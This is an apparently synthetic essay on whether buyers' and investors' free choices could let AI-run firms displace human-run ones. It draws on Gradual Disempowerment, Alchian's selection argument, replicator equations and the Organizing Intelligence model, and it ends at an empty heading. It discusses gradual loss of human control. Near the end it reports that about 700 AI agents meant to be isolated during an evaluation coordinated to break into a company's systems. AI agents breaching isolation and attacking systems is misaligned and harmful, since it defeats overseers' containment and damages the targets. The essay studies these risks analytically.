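# Whether buyers and investors would replace human-run firms with AI-run firms by choice

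## The claim that free choice could replace human-run firms

Firms in a market economy stay open while their customers pay them more than they spend, and close or sell up some time after that stops. In the last few years, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that this ordinary process could one day remove most of the firms in which people make the decisions, without anyone seizing control. In their account, customers would choose cheaper or better goods from firms run by AI systems, investors would choose the higher returns those firms earned, and firms run by people would shrink for lack of customers and investment.

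The argument classifies firms by who makes the main commercial decisions, such as prices, products, hiring and investment. In a human-run firm, people make these decisions and could decide otherwise. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make them, regardless of who owns the firm or does the manual work. A bakery is therefore AI-run if its human bakers follow recipes, rotas and prices chosen by software. A car plant full of robots is still human-run if its managers choose the models and prices. Many firms fall in between, and it takes some care to say when a manager who approves everything an AI system proposes is no longer making the decisions.

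A firm can be AI-run even if people own it and receive all of its profit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, discusses the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems operate.

With those definitions in place, the argument has five steps:

1. AI-run firms offer a lower price, or a better product at the same price.
2. Buyers switch to them.
3. Human-run firms lose revenue.
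4. Investors move capital to the firms that are gaining.
5. Human-run firms close, or hand their decisions to AI systems and so become AI-run themselves.

The claim is that human-run firms would disappear even if nobody used theft, fraud or threats. Buyers would spend their own money, investors would look for a better return, and the owners of struggling firms would decide when to give up. AI-run firms might cheat, as human-run firms sometimes do, but the process doesn't depend on it. The process would also speed up, because new investment would pay for more computing and lower prices, which would attract more buyers. But every step is an empirical claim that could turn out false. AI-run firms may not be cheaper, and buyers may not care enough about the difference.

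### Two accountancy firms

Suppose two partners run a town's only accountancy practice, which prepares annual accounts for 200 small businesses. Salaries, rent and software cost £150,000 a year, a sum that barely changes with the number of clients. The practice charges each client £900, so it takes in £180,000 and has £30,000 left over. Then an AI-run practice opens. It spends £40,000 a year on computing, insurance and a qualified person to sign the accounts, plus £100 for each client. Its AI system sets the fee at £600.

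A client who moves to the new firm saves £300. She was free to stay, the new firm was free to turn her away, and both expect to gain. That is all economists mean by voluntary exchange. The partners at her old firm lose her fee, but she had no obligation to hire them again.

The old practice needs 167 clients to break even, so it runs at a loss once 34 of its 200 have left. Matching the new price would not help, because even 200 clients at £600 each would bring in only £120,000, which is £30,000 less than its costs. The partners can cut their own pay for a while, as owners of small firms often do. If revenue stays below costs, the firm closes or withdraws from the market, which is called exit. Alternatively, the partners can buy a similar AI system, let it choose the fees, clients and staff, and remain partners in name, but the town would still lose its human-run practice.

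The newcomer cannot keep charging £600 for long if others can copy it. With 300 clients it spends about £233 on each, so a second AI-run practice of the same size could charge £500 and still make a good profit, and a third could charge £400. Competition would push the fee down until it was close to the cost. Clients would then get most of the saving, which would give those loyal to human-run practices a stronger reason to leave. Lower fees would also remove the profit margin that might have let an owner keep people in charge simply because he preferred it.

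When the same events happen in many towns and trades, they amount to market selection, in which profitable firms survive and grow while loss-making firms shrink and close. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that this could happen whether or not anyone was trying to maximise profit.

### The economic argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Much of the debate goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025). Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly imagined a sudden AI takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of human influence without a revolt. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people's labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive,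 educated and reasonably content. AI that does the work better would remove that dependence and weaken people's ability to steer.

They expect competitive pressure to drive most of this in the economy. A firm that delegates decisions to capable AI systems gets them faster and more cheaply, and a rival that refuses on principle loses business to it. AI systems are also easier to scale. An accountant takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time, whereas a developer can copy a trained system as many times as the hardware allows and run it through the night. An AI-run firm can therefore grow without waiting to find and train good people. People also shape the economy through capital allocation, by choosing as investors which ventures to fund. If AI systems choose better, investors who leave the choice to them will earn more, and AI systems will decide what gets built even where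 people still own the money.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of wealth and their influence over where the economy goes, but they may live more comfortably than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their own needs because they cannot compete for resources such as land and energy.

In the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge supposes that people start out owning all capital and that in each round of investment 1% of the value goes to newcomers, in this case AI systems acting for themselves. The human share then shrinks geometrically. If, for illustration, the economy also grows by 5% a round, then after 70 rounds people own a little under half of it but are about fifteen times richer than when they began.

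Millidge compares human owners of capital with Europe's landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics and came out of it, often peacefully, as minor players. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin and also cites kings who became figureheads. The kings are a poor precedent for a change without force. As a reader pointed out in the discussion under another critique of the paper, Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later monarchs gave up power knowing this. The landowners are a better precedent, though they lost power to other people, who had their own uses for the land.

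Published replies to this claim tend to conflate three questions: whether human-run firms would disappear, whether that would harm anyone, and whether the people whose choices caused it would endorse the result. A person can answer yes to any one and no to the others.

### Would it happen?

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how people and AI systems sort themselves into firms, gives a reason to doubt step one. Earlier machines had to work inside firms that people ran, but AI agents can coordinate with one another and form their own organisations. The model therefore allows for AI-run firms, but human teams can still outperform them. People have different strengths and weaknesses, so colleagues can cover for one another, while copies of one AI model tend to share the same gaps. A group of ordinary accountants may catch an error that a thousand copies of a better accountant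 all miss. Present AI systems are also fairly poor at coordinating. The result is theoretical, and a firm that could combine AI models with different weaknesses would reduce the human advantage.

For some time, human-run firms may compete with other human-run firms that use AI rather than with AI-run firms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, contends that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A practice whose partners use AI to halve their costs can drive a practice whose partners do not out of business, though both are human-run. Many closures would therefore provide little evidence about step five.

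In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that much of the American economy consists of inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and he does not expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. Such sectors become a larger part of the economy over time because of cost disease, the rising relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly. His point limits how many human-run firms free choice could replace, as well as how quickly, because a subsidised hospital does not close when a cheaper one opens.

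The most general objection comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He finds the gradual scenarios technologically deterministic because they present technical progress as driving social change and leave out the people who would obstruct it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, every feedback loop reinforces the risk, so society moves towards disaster with no serious opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

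The reply is that in a market, those who hold back lose to those who go ahead. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues this forcefully in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that goes further than the paper it defends. He doubts that rules requiring human oversight would hold, because other countries could undercut any that imposed them, and because an overseer who knows that the AI system decides better than he does, and that arguing slows the firm down, will simply approve its decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on individual restraint. It is weaker against Jedlička, who has in mind organised movements and conflict, which can change the rules for every competitor at once. However, Jedlička offers his historical cases as heuristics, and they make resistance likely but leave open whether it would succeed.

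### Would it harm anyone?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but argues that somebody will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. He sees no reason why competition should push AI systems into owning anything, since an owner can compete by letting them make money for him without oversight. His objection does not challenge the claim that AI-run firms would replace human-run firms, but it disputes what follows, since the human owners would keep the proceeds.

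Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the systems are aligned, meaning they do what the people they serve want. He fears concentration of power, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. He guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or catastrophe through misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied, in the discussion under the notes, that income in a person's name need not give that person any say. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can no longer decide what it collects or spend the money. Kulveit added that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital depend on the state more heavily. Davidson asked why, since everyone already depends on the state for everything. Another participant answered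 that a worker who loses their savings still has a wage, while a pensioner who does may starve. Kulveit also pointed to Millidge's essay, in which the landowners fell behind partly because most of the growth went to new firms in which they had no stake. Davidson expects people to avoid that mistake by having AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients today.

Cowen responds to the paper itself in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He argues that humans were never in control, that ownership of AI will probably be widespread, and that the paper gives no real argument for expecting a critical mass of AI systems to collude against people. Mowshowitz rightly replies that the argument requires no collusion, since the accountancy practice closed without any. He is less persuasive when he says that AI systems will soon stop being anyone's property because many people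 will choose to set them free. Some may, but how many would, and with how much money, is a guess.

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises an essay whose author expects AI to take over all work, including founding businesses. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and nobody can overtake anyone else by starting a firm. This lack of mobility could be harmful even if everyone were rich.

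A commenter on Millidge's essay thinks human disempowerment is probably inevitable and not necessarily bad, and suggests that people who recoil from it do so out of loyalty to their species. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from human interests and reaches the milder conclusion that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Both positions differ from that of Mowshowitz, who expects people to die out. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about whether being in charge has any value apart from its results.

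### Would the choosers endorse it?

People can make a series of sensible choices and dislike the result. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one way this could happen to owners of firms. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but bears only a small part of the sales lost when those workers spend less, because the loss is spread across many firms. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and in the model owners lose along with workers. The owners know this is happening but cannot stop it by themselves. The result assumes that AI displaces workers faster than the economy can find them new jobs, which nobody has established. If that assumption holds, owners have no reason to endorse the outcome, even though their own choices helped produce it.

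Buyers could be in a similar position for a simpler reason. If 60 of the old practice's 200 clients leave, it loses £24,000 a year and closes, and the 140 who were content to pay £900 lose the accountants they preferred. Some of the 60 will not care. Others may have liked having the partners in town and been willing to pay the extra £300 to keep them there, but they never had that option, because no single client could have saved the practice by staying. Each client chose only between two sets of accounts at two prices, so her choice is evidence of what she thought of the saving, but not of whether she wanted the partners gone.

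## How markets select firms

Good intentions could not save the partners in the accountancy example. Economists have argued since 1950 over how generally markets select firms regardless of intentions. Whether and how quickly AI-run firms could displace human-run firms depends on the answer.

### Alchian's argument from uncertainty

In the late 1940s the economists Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup argued over whether businessmen set prices and hire workers by the calculations in economics textbooks. Lester said they did not, so the textbooks were wrong, and Machlup said they did. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008), a history of the episode, quotes Armen Alchian's later remark that both positions were irrelevant. Levallois thinks Alchian's work on military planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute for the US Air Force, convinced him that uncertainty was the main difficulty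 for the textbook theory.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian begins by arguing that no one can follow the instruction "maximise profit". Suppose a firm's partners must choose between opening a second office, which might earn or lose a great deal, and buying better software, which would probably bring a modest gain. Because the ranges of possible results overlap, the partners can prefer one range to the other, but they cannot know which choice will yield more.

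Realized profit determines which firms survive, however good or bad their reasoning was. That profit need not be the largest possible, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. So the long survival of human-run firms is evidence that they did better than other human-run firms, but not evidence of how they would do against AI-run firms.

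Alchian shows how little foresight market selection needs by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so someone who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the travellers knew which road to take. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, although no traveller will have changed route.

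In his example from business, wages rise, and every owner tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce to wages. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour. AI-run firms could take over a trade in the same way, without any owner of an existing firm deciding to hand decisions to an AI system. This would require some people to start AI-run firms and the other firms to lose money.

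Alchian also warned against mistaking luck for skill, using an example from the French mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. If the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. Anyone who met only those pairs might credit the leading players with skill. Likewise, a few AI-run firms with ten profitable years would be weak evidence that AI systems manage better, unless we also knew how many such firms had started.

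People do not act at random, and Alchian brings purpose back into his account through imitation. Owners cannot work out the best course, so they copy whatever seems to have worked for others. This is how firms in a trade come to share a customary markup or advertising budget. Copying is imperfect, and some of the errors turn out to be improvements, which others then copy. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Partners who hand their decisions to the AI system their rival uses are imitating in Alchian's sense.

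He did not think that copying and experimenting would lead firms to the best possible arrangement. He compared an owner who improves by small steps to a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks. It can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the heap it might first have to go down.

### From surviving to maximising

Other economists made the claim stronger. Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, argued in 1951 that under intense competition only firms close to the best possible position will survive in the long run, so economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit. Milton Friedman used the same idea in 1953 to defend the textbook assumption of profit maximisation. He wrote that a firm whose behaviour happens to agree with maximisation will prosper and expand, while any other firm will lose resources and can stay open only if someone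 supplies more from outside. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary research on business strategy, points out that Alchian's version is much milder, because he expected the survivors to be better than their competitors but not necessarily the best possible.

On Alchian's version, an owner who wants to keep people in charge can do so for as long as the firm makes some profit, even if handing the decisions to AI would earn more. On Friedman's, the lower profit eventually drives the firm out of business. The claim that human-run firms would disappear almost everywhere depends on something close to Friedman's version, though Alchian's is enough to explain why firms close when AI-run rivals push prices below their costs. Friedman also allowed for resources from outside the firm, which a subsidy, a rich owner or a loyal investor can supply for a long time.

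Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, published the main early criticism in 1952. Darwin expected a struggle for existence because organisms multiply geometrically while their numbers stay roughly constant, which means more are born than can survive. Firms do not breed, and in extracts quoted in the blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020), Penrose argues that economists can explain why new firms keep arriving only by assuming that people like to make money and try to make as much as they can. If people acted at random, nothing would ensure that more firms started than could survive, and a badly managed firm might last forever because it had no rival.

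Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help. In a student conference paper, Gojon (2023) writes that Penrose replied that Alchian's argument gave the same results as profit maximisation only if one assumed intense competition, and that a model of random action gave no reason to assume it.

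Her criticism shows that selection depends on new firms entering the market. It does not undo the argument about AI-run firms, because people who expect to make money will start them. But a trade in which nobody can or will start an AI-run firm will keep its human-run firms however inefficient they are, and entry often depends on the law. In the accountancy example, the new practice had to pay a qualified person to sign the accounts. A rule requiring the same person to prepare them might have kept the practice out.

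Penrose also had a moral worry that talk of natural laws drew attention away from human decisions and public policy and gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'", even of inevitability. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, finds that most later readers overlooked this worry. Penrose cited John D. Rockefeller, who had defended large businesses as the survival of the fittest and compared them to a prize rose that a gardener grows by sacrificing the buds around it. She softened towards evolutionary economics late in life, but her warning applies to writing about AI, in which "competitive pressure" can sound like a natural force.

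Sidney Winter raised a different problem in 1964. Friedman had said that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be anything, including habit or chance. But if a firm makes a good decision by chance one year, it may spend the profit on a bad one the next. Profit can favour a way of doing business only if firms stick to it as they grow. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) builds simulated markets on this idea. Its firms follow routines, which are settled ways of pricing, producing and investing that change slowly. AI-run firms might satisfy Winter's condition better than human-run firms, since an owner can install the same system in a second branch, whereas a good manager's habits are hard to teach.

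Besides Winter's condition, selection requires profitable firms to invest their profits, or other people's money, in expansion. If the owner withdraws all the profit each year, the best firm in the country may never take customers from firms outside its town. Even with stable routines, steady entry and plenty of reinvestment, selection can only act on firms that people have started. If every AI-run firm in a trade is bad, the better human-run firms will survive, although a good AI-run firm might have beaten them.

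### The speed of replacement

Evolutionary economists often describe selection with the replicator equation, which they share with biologists. In one common form it is

ds/dt = A × s × (f − F)

Here s is a firm's market share, f is a measure of its advantage, such as profitability or productivity, and F is the average of f over all firms, weighted by market share. A is a positive number that sets how strongly market shares respond to differences in f. A firm gains share when f is above F and loses share when f is below F, at a rate proportional to the share it already has. Because F rises as the better firms grow, a firm that was above average in one decade can be below average in the next without getting any worse.

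If a market consists of AI-run firms with a joint share s and human-run firms with the rest, the equation is simpler when written in terms of the odds, meaning the AI-run share divided by the human-run share. The odds grow at a constant rate, equal to A times the gap in advantage between the two groups.

An entrant with 1 per cent of the market has odds of 1 to 99. To reach half the market, or odds of 1 to 1, it must multiply its odds by 99. This takes about 94 years (ln 99 / ln 1.05) if the odds grow by 5 per cent a year, about 11 years if they grow by 50 per cent a year, and about 7 years if they double every year.

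| Yearly growth in the odds | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 94 | 139 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If an entrant's odds grow by 5 per cent a year, its share rises from 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent in the first ten years, which most people in the trade would not notice. Once it holds half the market, the same growth rate gains it 1.2 per cent of the market every year. Even if the odds grow by 50 per cent a year, the entrant has only about 7 per cent after five years and nearly half six years later. A small share for AI-run firms today is therefore consistent with either rapid replacement or almost none, and the growth in the odds is more informative than the share.

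Human-run firms can lose market share without exiting the market. Suppose the ratio of AI-run firms' sales to human-run firms' sales grows by 5 per cent a year while the whole market grows by 3 per cent. When AI-run firms reach half the market, human-run firms as a group are still selling slightly more each year. Their sales begin to fall once the AI-run share is somewhat over 60 per cent. In a shrinking market, their sales would fall from the start.

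How firms finance their growth strongly affects how quickly AI-run firms could gain market share. If AI-run firms earn 20 per cent a year on their capital, human-run firms earn 12 per cent, and both reinvest half, AI-run firms grow by 10 per cent a year and human-run firms by 6 per cent. The odds, meaning the AI-run share divided by the human-run share, then rise by just under 4 per cent a year, so AI-run firms take about 124 years to go from 1 per cent of the market to half. If human-run firms reinvested everything while AI-run firms still reinvested half, human-run firms would grow by 12 per cent and gain share. For the odds to rise by 50 per cent a year while human-run firms grow by 6 per cent, AI-run firms would have to grow by 59 per cent a year. Very few firms could fund that from their own profits, so they would need outside investors or a trade in which growth takes little capital.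 Accountancy may be such a trade if firms rent their computing, and growth there would be limited by how readily clients switch.

The equation behind all these figures treats the gap in advantage as fixed, but a real gap changes as firms grow. Kodak's managers could have used it in 1995 to draw a reassuring curve that would have proved wrong.

 Film was then highly profitable, and digital cameras were expensive and took poor pictures. Within about ten years the advantage had reversed.

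### Theorems that limit the argument

Since the 1990s, economists trying to prove the selection argument have found that it holds only under certain conditions. Blume and Easley survey these results in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Among them is a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who conclude that when profits depend partly on luck, the firms that survive are not the ones that maximise expected profit.

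In their model, maximising expected profit means maximising the expected present value of all the firm's future dividends. Owners prefer money sooner, so beyond a certain level of reserves they do better to take the rest out. But a firm that caps its reserves will eventually meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. Suppose a firm keeps enough to survive one bad year but not two in a row, refills its reserves after every good year, and has a one in ten chance of a bad year. On average it will last about 110 years. If it kept enough for two bad years, it would last about 1,100, but its owners would collect their dividends later. A cautious family firm could therefore outlive an AI-run competitor told to maximise expected dividends. At these odds the effect is slow, and a large cost advantage would outweigh it.

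In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) study an economy in which each owner has one firm, nobody can borrow, and firms buy each year's inputs with retained earnings. In this setting Friedman's claim partly holds. If two owners are equally patient, and one owner's firm maximises profit and consistently earns a higher return, the other firm shrinks to nothing.

Patience can reverse the result, however, because a firm's success against its rivals depends on its return multiplied by the weight its owner gives to the future. Suppose the owner of a human-run firm values spending next year at 96 per cent of spending this year, and earns 5 per cent. The product is 0.96 × 1.05, or 1.008. The owner of an AI-run firm earns 8 per cent but values next year's spending at only 92 per cent of this year's, so the product is 0.92 × 1.08, or 0.994. While those figures hold,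 the AI-run firm loses ground to the human-run firm because its owner keeps spending the profits.

Blume and Easley also show that the economy need not end up in an efficient state, even though only profit maximisers persist. As profitable firms expand they change prices, and the new prices can make a different kind of firm more profitable. In some of their examples output and prices cycle for ever, or move irregularly without repeating. In their 2007 survey they add that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. The growth of AI-run firms could change prices in a similar way. If AI-run accountants expanded quickly, they might push up the price of computing, and the accountants they displaced might accept lower pay. Both changes would help the remaining human-run practices. Whether those practices survived would depend on how far pay could fall before people left the trade.

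Investors may not correct all this by moving money to the best firms. In Blume and Easley's 2002 paper, if every investor has correct expectations, nobody invests in a firm that does not maximise profit, so such firms never operate and the market has none to eliminate. If investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on whether the investors who believe in it keep their wealth. Blume and Easley give examples in which mistaken investors grow richer and keep unprofitable ways of doing business alive by funding them.

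An investor's wealth depends on saving as well as on judgement. Suppose two investors divide their money each year between an asset that pays in good years and one that pays in bad years, and good years come 60 per cent of the time. One puts 60 per cent of her money in the first asset and 40 per cent in the second, which is the best rule for long-run growth. The other splits his money equally. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, hers grows relative to his by about 2 per cent a year on average. Starting with 1 per cent of their joint wealth, she would need about 230 years to own half of it. If he saves 95 per cent of his wealth each year and she saves 92 per cent, his wealth grows faster than hers on average, despite his worse forecasts.

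Blume and Easley and others have proved that if investors can trade on every possible event and are all equally patient, only those with the most accurate beliefs keep any wealth in the long run. The proof fails when some risks cannot be traded. Over-optimistic investors can then push an asset's price so high that sensible investors prefer to spend their money now, so their share of wealth declines. So better AI forecasts would not by themselves bring most capital under AI management. Money can move much faster when savers switch managers, because the shift does not depend on the worse manager's clients growing poor.

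### How strongly real markets select

Organizations and Markets' *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) raises a practical question about Friedman's version: is selection fast and precise enough to assume that the surviving firms are efficient? The size of the differences between firms suggests that it is not. In a 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. These gaps tend to last for years, which would not happen if customers and capital moved quickly to the best producers.

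Part of the explanation is that efficiency and profitability differ. Most studies measure productivity by sales, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson, avoided this by studying eleven fairly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and sugar, for which the American census of manufactures recorded physical quantities as well as revenue between 1977 and 1997. Physically more efficient plants tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency helped plants survive, but strong demand for their products mattered more. New plants also charged less than established ones, so measures based on sales understated the new plants' efficiency.

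This is mildly encouraging for human-run firms. If even concrete sellers can survive because demand for their product is strong, partly because they are close to their customers, then an accountant whose clients know and trust her may survive with higher costs than an AI-run rival. But demand protects a firm only while buyers keep it up, and census data ending in 1997 cannot show how they would respond to an AI-run supplier.

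Giovanni Dosi, Daniele Moschella, Emanuele Pugliese and Federico Tamagni tested the replicator idea more directly in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), using manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. If the equation described markets well, firms that were more productive than their rivals should have grown faster. They found only a weak tendency for this to happen, which means that A in the equation was small. A firm's own improvement in productivity from one year to the next explained more of its growth than its productivity relative to competitors did, and most of the variation in growth had other causes.

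In the United States, the tendency of more productive businesses to add more jobs also seems to have weakened. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda studied why jobs had been moving between American businesses less than they did in the 1980s. They found that a business with a given productivity advantage added fewer jobs than a similar business would have in earlier decades. Differences in productivity between businesses had widened, so the decline did not come from businesses becoming more alike. They also found signs that the weaker response to productivity had held back productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

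All these estimates come from competition among human-run firms, where cost gaps are mostly moderate, so they are better evidence about A than about the gap that AI-run firms might open. The time an entrant needs is inversely proportional to A times the gap, so both matter equally to the speed. If a cost advantage would take AI-run firms from 1 per cent of a market to half in 11 years, the same advantage would need about 91 years in a market that responded an eighth as strongly. In that less responsive market, an advantage eight times as large would bring the time back to 11 years.

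## When AI-run firms can undersell human-run firms

The accountancy example assumed that the AI-run practice had lower costs. A real AI-run practice would have lower costs only if its AI systems were good both at the work and at working together. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, works out how each of these abilities affects a firm's costs.

### Competence and coordination

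Workers in the model are either people or copies of an AI system. Competence is their skill at the tasks, and coordination is their ability to work with others, for instance by handing over a job without losing information the next worker needs.

Skilled people are scarce, so they can earn a premium when many firms want them. Anyone can run another copy of an AI system by paying for computing, so the copies earn no premium. Competition then pushes the price of what they make down towards the cost of computing.

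Two effects link a firm's size to its output per worker. Dividing the work among more people makes each of them more productive, quickly at first and then hardly at all. But each new colleague also takes up the others' attention, and better coordination reduces that loss. In the paper's numerical example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is competence and c is the average coordination of the workers. If c is below 1, adding workers eventually does more harm than good. The proportional gain from one more worker is 1.75/(1+m)² and the proportional loss is (1−c)/(1+m). The two are equal at

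best size = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

The best firm has 6 workers when c is 0.75, the value for most people in the example, 16.5 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. At 1 there is no best size, because every extra worker raises everyone's output a little. Above 1, output per worker grows without limit. In a large market, one AI firm would then supply almost everything.

The formula for firm size does not include competence. If AI systems became twice as skilled but no better at coordinating, AI-only firms would produce twice as much with the same number of copies. The 1.75 is illustrative, and the three call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'", but their general model keeps this separation between competence and coordination.

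### Why people with different skills can beat a better AI

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. Firms need both skills, and a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in each, which stays close to the lower of the two. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5.

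Suppose an AI system scores 4 at both. Its competence is 4, more than twice that of any of the twelve people working alone, but the team outperforms it. Running more copies does not help, because their average score is still 4.

The example also includes two coordinators, who score only 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. On her own, a coordinator would earn 0.70 times the cost of running one AI copy, less than anyone else. In a team with three coders and three writers, she earns 2.41 times that cost, because she makes the other six more productive. An accountancy practice may have a partner like this, who would rank last on a test of individual skill but notices when two colleagues are using different versions of a client's figures.

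### The threshold near 0.85

To find out when AI-only firms become cheaper, Imas, Koh and Legg set the cost of an AI copy at 1 and assume that nobody will work for less than 1. A balanced human team of six produces about 13.8 units per person, so 100 units cost at least 7.26. The AI system scores 4 at both tasks, and its coordination improves step by step. The formula then gives these costs for AI-only firms in a market large enough for them to reach their best size:

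| AI coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Output per copy | Cost of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 11.0 | 9.07 |
| 0.80 | 7.75 | 12.2 | 8.19 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 7.30 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 6.39 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 | 5.46 |

The AI firm's cost falls below the human team's once coordination exceeds about 0.852. Just below that point, all twelve coders and writers have jobs in human-only firms, and just above it, none do. The AI system is still worse than the human team at the tasks, but the AI firm costs less because it can use the advantages of a larger firm.

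Below the threshold, human-only firms survive because their workers take pay cuts. Coders and writers earn 1.14 when AI coordination is 0.80, and their pay falls to 1 as coordination approaches 0.852. The partners in the accountancy example also cut their own pay. How long workers can keep doing this depends on the lowest pay they will accept. If they would work for 0.5, an AI copy would have to produce more than 27 units to undersell them, but a system that scores 4 can produce at most about 23 while its coordination is below 1. The 0.852 threshold is therefore specific to one example, and a modest change in the lowest pay people will accept could move it a long way.

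Firms can also replace people gradually without closing. In another version of the example, no firm closes as the AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.4 and its coordination stays at 0.96. A firm that employs both people and AI copies has about 4.6 human specialists when the AI scores 3, about 2.4 when it scores 3.15, and none by 3.30.

Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly depends on how well firms do when they mix the two. If a mixed firm does better than the average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm, firms will mix, and the human share will fall gradually as AI improves. This is likely when people and AI are good at different tasks. If a mixed firm does worse than that average, firms will be either all-human or all-AI, and a small improvement in AI can make them switch from one to the other. This could happen if AI systems coordinate much better than people, because each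 person added would then hold back a large firm. Human employment in the same trade could decline slowly and then drop suddenly.

"Sudden" here means that a small improvement in AI produces a large shift in the market, though that shift may still take many years. The model compares where markets end up and leaves out how long they take to get there. Just past the threshold, the cost gap between AI-run and human-run firms is close to zero, so under the replicator equation the AI-run share would barely grow at first.

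A small market can protect people even from much better AI, because a giant firm needs many customers. In the version of the example where people will work for as little as 0.25, all twelve specialists keep their jobs when AI scores 12 at both tasks and 1.05 at coordination, because the market is too small for the AI firm to use its full advantage. Their firms survive, but the specialists earn 0.27 each, down from 4.15 before AI arrived, and many owners and staff would refuse to work for so little.

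### What the model leaves out

Buyers in the model care only about price, so it leaves out any loyalty to human suppliers. Anyone can start a firm, and every firm that operates breaks even. Firms can copy the only AI system without limit at a fixed price for computing, so the model also leaves out AI firms that push up the price of computing as they expand or that combine different AI systems. Imas and his co-authors add that regulation, competition among AI providers and rigid supply contracts would probably keep a single giant firm from taking over a real market, and they stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

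The model also sorts firms by who does the work rather than by who makes the decisions, so a shop with human staff and an AI manager would count as mixed. Most AI-run businesses tried so far are of this kind, and the model does not show whether an AI managing people would do better than a person managing AI.

*Organizing Intelligence* may be most useful for identifying what to measure. In the studies it cites, output grew in proportion to the number of AI agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raised output by only 39 to 60 per cent. In a large firm in the model, that power is the coordination value c, so these estimates are well below 0.85. They leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons for using many agents. No one has measured human teams in the same way, and the 0.75 for people is made up.

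Agents can also coordinate extensively on the wrong task, producing nothing a firm could sell. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together to break into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

### What AI-run businesses have earned

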